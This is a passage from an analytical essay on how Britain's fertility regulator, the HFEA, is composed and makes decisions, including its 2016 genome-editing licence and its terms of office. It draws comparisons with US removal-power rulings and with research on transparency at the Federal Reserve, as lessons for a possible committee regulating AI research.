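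Parliament can also permit new techniques through regulations. In 2015 it approved mitochondrial donation, which gives a child healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) from a donor's egg. An HFEA committee decides whether each patient may have the treatment. The committee received three applications in the year to March 2026, according to HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026).

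### A lay chair and a lay majority

*Schedule 1 The Authority* of the 1990 Act sets the membership rules. The health secretary appoints all the members. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups.

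The HFEA's board has 14 members. If that includes the chair and deputy, four or five of the other twelve are professionals, which leaves nine or ten lay members. The professionals could not outvote the lay members at a full meeting, whereas an American IRB needs only one outsider. If most of the members at a meeting are professionals, the chair can stop a vote.

However, a lay member need not be an ordinary citizen. A judge, a bishop or a former civil servant would qualify. The Act reserves no seats for patients, embryo donors or members of the public chosen by lottery.

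The rule on chairs also affects the Licence Committee, which decides on new research projects, because the chair appoints it. Voters are several steps away from the committee. They elect the House of Commons, the prime minister who commands its support picks the health secretary, the health secretary picks the HFEA's chair, and the chair picks the committee.

### The genome-editing licence of 2016

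In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked to use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, on embryos left over from fertility treatment. She wanted to disable particular genes to learn what they do in an embryo's first days. Her project already had a licence dating from 2005, so she applied to renew and extend it.

The HFEA first sends a research application to outside scientists. Its inspectors then visit the laboratory, and the Licence Committee decides. The authority aims to process most of the complete applications it receives within four months, according to its *Applying for a research licence*.

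Both scientists who reviewed Niakan's application doubted that she could get enough embryos at the right stage. One could not support the research on the information then available, and the other suggested a different way of disabling genes. Niakan answered their points in detail.

Four members of the Licence Committee met on 14 January 2016. A geneticist, Andy Greenfield, was in the chair, and his deputy was a bishop, Lee Rayfield. The minutes, published as HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), explain how they applied the law:

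1. They treated the supply of embryos as a question of whether the research was feasible, which they did not think should affect the licence.
2. They found human embryos necessary because mouse embryos at the same stage lack some of the gene products under study, and stem cells cannot reproduce everything that happens in an early embryo.
3. They accepted CRISPR as a justified technique, since other studies suggested it was efficient and precise.
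4. They found that the work served three of the permitted purposes, and renewed the licence for three years.

Niakan still needed approval from a separate research ethics committee, which had at first told her to wait for the HFEA to license the new work. But the HFEA's guidance was that ethics approval should come first, as a minister explained in UKPOL's *Robert Flello* (2016). Because both committees had a veto, each could have held up the project by waiting for the other. The Licence Committee avoided this by granting the licence on condition that no editing began before ethics approval. It also asked to see the project's annual data and to decide any later application itself rather than leave it to staff, who can handle routine renewals.

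The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, which campaigns against abortion, accused the authority of sanctioning the abuse of embryos (SPUC, 2016). Its main disagreement is with Parliament, which had long allowed research that destroys embryos. Campaigners can press elected politicians to change that law, but they have nobody comparable to lobby if a committee writes its own criteria.

### Refusals and appeals

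Between 2004 and 2014, the HFEA granted 158 research licences and refused four (about 2.5%), according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. Three of the refusals were in 2004. In June 2023 a health minister, Lord Markham, said that the Licence Committee had rejected no research application since March 2011 (Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2023)).

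The low refusal rate may reflect leniency, but the law also deters the most contentious projects, because no scientist would apply to do something it forbids, such as keeping an embryo for a month. As with other committees, the figures exclude plans that scientists changed or withdrew before a decision. Unlike in China, the public knows how many refusals there were, because members of Parliament can ask.

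HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) contains the current rules. The Licence Committee has up to seven members and needs three present to meet. Nobody present may abstain, and a tied vote means no licence. Under these rules, two of the four members who met in 2016 could have refused Niakan's licence. The committee must give reasons for every decision, so a minority can't quietly block a project as it could in China.

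Before a refusal becomes final, the committee must give notice, and the applicant has 28 days to ask for a hearing. A different panel, normally made up of people who are not HFEA members, considers the case. An applicant who loses can appeal to a separate Appeals Committee. This gives applicants a much better second chance than the Navajo or Chinese boards do, since those boards reconsider their own decisions. Opponents of a licence cannot use these appeals, but they can ask a court whether the authority broke the law.

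### Decisions that Parliament had not foreseen

The authority's legitimacy was weakest when scientists proposed something the Act did not mention. In the mid-2000s, teams at King's College London and Newcastle University wanted to make embryos by removing most of the DNA from animal eggs and putting in human DNA. The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report* explains that Parliament had not anticipated such embryos in 1990, and that people disagreed about whether the Act covered them. The HFEA considered the law "far from explicit".

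The authority spent about a year on the question before its Licence Committee granted each team a one-year licence, according to Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA authorises research using human-animal hybrid embryos*. The law did not explicitly cover such embryos until the 2008 amendments, so appointed members settled a new ethical question before elected legislators did.

The authority had no clearly better option. If the Act did not apply, the scientists might have gone ahead without a licence. If it did, a refusal would also have been an ethical decision by unelected people. The short licences were a sensible compromise because Parliament could step in before either team had long-term permission.

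The same problem has come up with embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to resemble early embryos. In July 2025 the government said it had made no formal assessment of how to regulate them (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025).

Critics have also questioned who gets onto the authority. In 2001 Lord Alton, a longstanding opponent of embryo research, asked when the government would next review the membership, and whether it would bar scientists from reviewing applications if they had submitted, or meant to submit, one of their own (Hansard 2001). The lay majority limits the influence of certain occupations but has no effect on members' opinions. A health secretary who favours embryo research could fill all the lay seats with people who agree. Someone who thinks the research is always wrong could hardly apply an Act that permits it, but opponents may reasonably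 feel that nobody on the authority represents them.

The HFEA's funding is also a concern because it gives the authority a financial interest in busy clinics, though probably not in approving more research. Fees and bank interest provide about 85% of its income, which fell in 2025–26 when fertility clinics treated fewer patients.

### Stalled reform

HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) proposed changes to the Act. In January 2026 the government was still "continuing to engage" with the authority about them (Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026)), and the annual report published that summer confirmed that reform had not progressed during the year. Most of the authority's requests in its June briefing concern clinics. It wants an explicit duty to protect patients, power over fertility services sold online, and the ability to fine a clinic rather than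 suspend its licence.

The House of Lords debated the law that month. One speaker wanted a "future-proofing" reform but saw a risk that "legislators will pile in with restrictions" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The speaker may well be right, but this is an awkward argument to make about a system whose legitimacy comes from Parliament. Leaving the Act alone means relying on choices legislators made in 1990 and 2008, but a law flexible enough to cover every future technique would pass more ethical decisions to appointees. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, wants extensive public deliberation before any reform.

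### Terms that a minister can renew

HFEA members serve terms of up to three years, and the Act lets the health secretary reappoint them any number of times. A member who becomes bankrupt or receives a prison sentence of three months or more loses the seat automatically. Otherwise, the health secretary may remove a member only for missing six months of meetings without permission, or for being unable or unfit to do the job. The health secretary can also suspend a member who may meet one of these conditions, for up to six months at first.

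A minister therefore can't lawfully dismiss a member for granting an unpopular licence, but can decline to reappoint them when their term ends. A health secretary who stayed in office for three years would decide at least once who held each seat. This doesn't prove that a minister has ever used reappointment to influence a licence.

Evidence from American courts suggests that the possibility of reappointment affects decisions. *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009), by the law professor Joanna Shepherd, examined nearly all the decisions of state supreme courts between 1995 and 1998. Judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them tended to favour that branch in their rulings, while those who did not need reappointment showed no such tendency. This finding supports long single terms, like the nine years that judges of the European Court of Human Rights have served since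 2010. The effect might be smaller at the HFEA, where members work only a few days a month and few depend on the pay.

Limiting people to one term has costs, though. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, used differences in term limits to compare American state governors. They separated two effects:

- **Accountability:** among governors who had served equally long, those who could run again had higher economic growth and lower taxes and borrowing costs than those who could not.
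- **Competence:** among governors in the same position under the term limit, those in a later term did better than those in their first, partly because of experience and partly because voters had already removed some of the worst.

A term limit gives up some of both. The comparison with a veto committee is loose, because voters can see a state's taxes but nobody can easily tell whether a committee refused the right projects. If performance is hard to judge, the chance of reappointment does less to encourage good work and may mostly encourage members to please the minister. That favours a single term, long enough for lay members to learn the subject.

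The HFEA limits outside experts on its scientific advisory committee, who have no vote, to two terms of up to three years each. The Act sets no such limit for voting members.

### Fixed terms after Trump v. Slaughter

Members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had much stronger protection from dismissal on paper than HFEA members. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

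Slaughter sued and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, that the restriction on dismissal was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction.

The ruling leaves the seven-year term in place, but the term no longer guarantees any time in office. With five seats and staggered seven-year terms, a president could normally expect to fill about three seats in four years ($5 \times \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 2.9$). Now a president can remove all five commissioners in a day. The term still sets the latest date by which a commissioner must leave or be reappointed.

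Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling on democratic grounds, arguing that officials who use the president's power answer to the people through the president, and that this works only if the president can dismiss them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court was discarding a "democratic regime", according to FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. Elected legislators had chosen to protect the commissioners from dismissal. Roberts's argument, like the case for political review of grants, suits broad policy better than individual decisions, because a president could also use the threat of dismissal to obtain a favour for one company.

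The ruling would probably apply to a federal committee with a veto over private AI research. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" an instruction from Congress against private parties. Refusing a company a licence seems to fit that description. The case did not concern universities' own committees or city bodies like the Cambridge board.

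On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI committee would lack.

Congress still has ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation of members, a minimum attendance for decisions, or more than a simple majority of votes. For a veto committee, the effect of a minimum attendance rule would depend on what happens to research when the committee can't make a decision. Suppose a committee of seven needs four members to meet, and the president dismisses four. The remaining three can neither approve research nor object to it, so all research stops if it needs the committee's approval, but can proceed if it needs only the absence of an objection. A president could therefore get either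 result without persuading any member, at least until replacements arrived.

Britain's HFEA has almost the reverse arrangement, with short terms but real limits on dismissal. Parliament could repeal those limits, which are in an ordinary Act, but a health secretary who wanted to dismiss members freely would have to ask for the repeal in public.

### How publication changes what members say

The full HFEA normally meets in public at least six times a year and posts recordings on its website. These meetings deal with policy, and the chair can hold part of them in private. Licence Committee meetings are closed, but the HFEA publishes the minutes with the reasons for each decision.

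The minutes don't usually show who said what or how anyone voted, unless a member asks for their own vote to be recorded. In March 2016 a member of the House of Lords asked who had decided to overrule the scientists who reviewed Niakan's application (Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2016)). The minutes name the four people present but don't give their individual views. That month the HFEA also said it could not confirm who had changed its practice on posting plain-language summaries of research applications awaiting a decision (Parallel Parliament). Staff had made the change without a vote of the members. Readers can therefore challenge the authority's reasons but often can't hold a particular person responsible.

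The best evidence on the effects of fuller publication comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Until 1993, most of its members did not know that staff kept transcripts of their meetings. When this became public, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. Researchers could then compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

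Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's interest rate proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the language of the meetings and compared new members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. After the change, new members seemed to prepare more carefully and brought more topics into the discussion of the economy. They also took less part in the back-and-forth over policy and kept closer to what others were saying. By a measure of members' influence on later discussion, the benefit of better preparation appeared to outweigh the loss from conformity.

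The balance might be different for a veto committee. Interest-rate setters are economists with large staffs, whereas lay members could stop asking basic questions for fear of looking ignorant, and those questions are often their most useful contribution. Members reviewing military AI might also fear harassment if their votes were known. Publishing the reasons at once and the transcript later would reduce both problems. But with three-year terms and a five-year delay, many members would have left before anybody could read what they had said.
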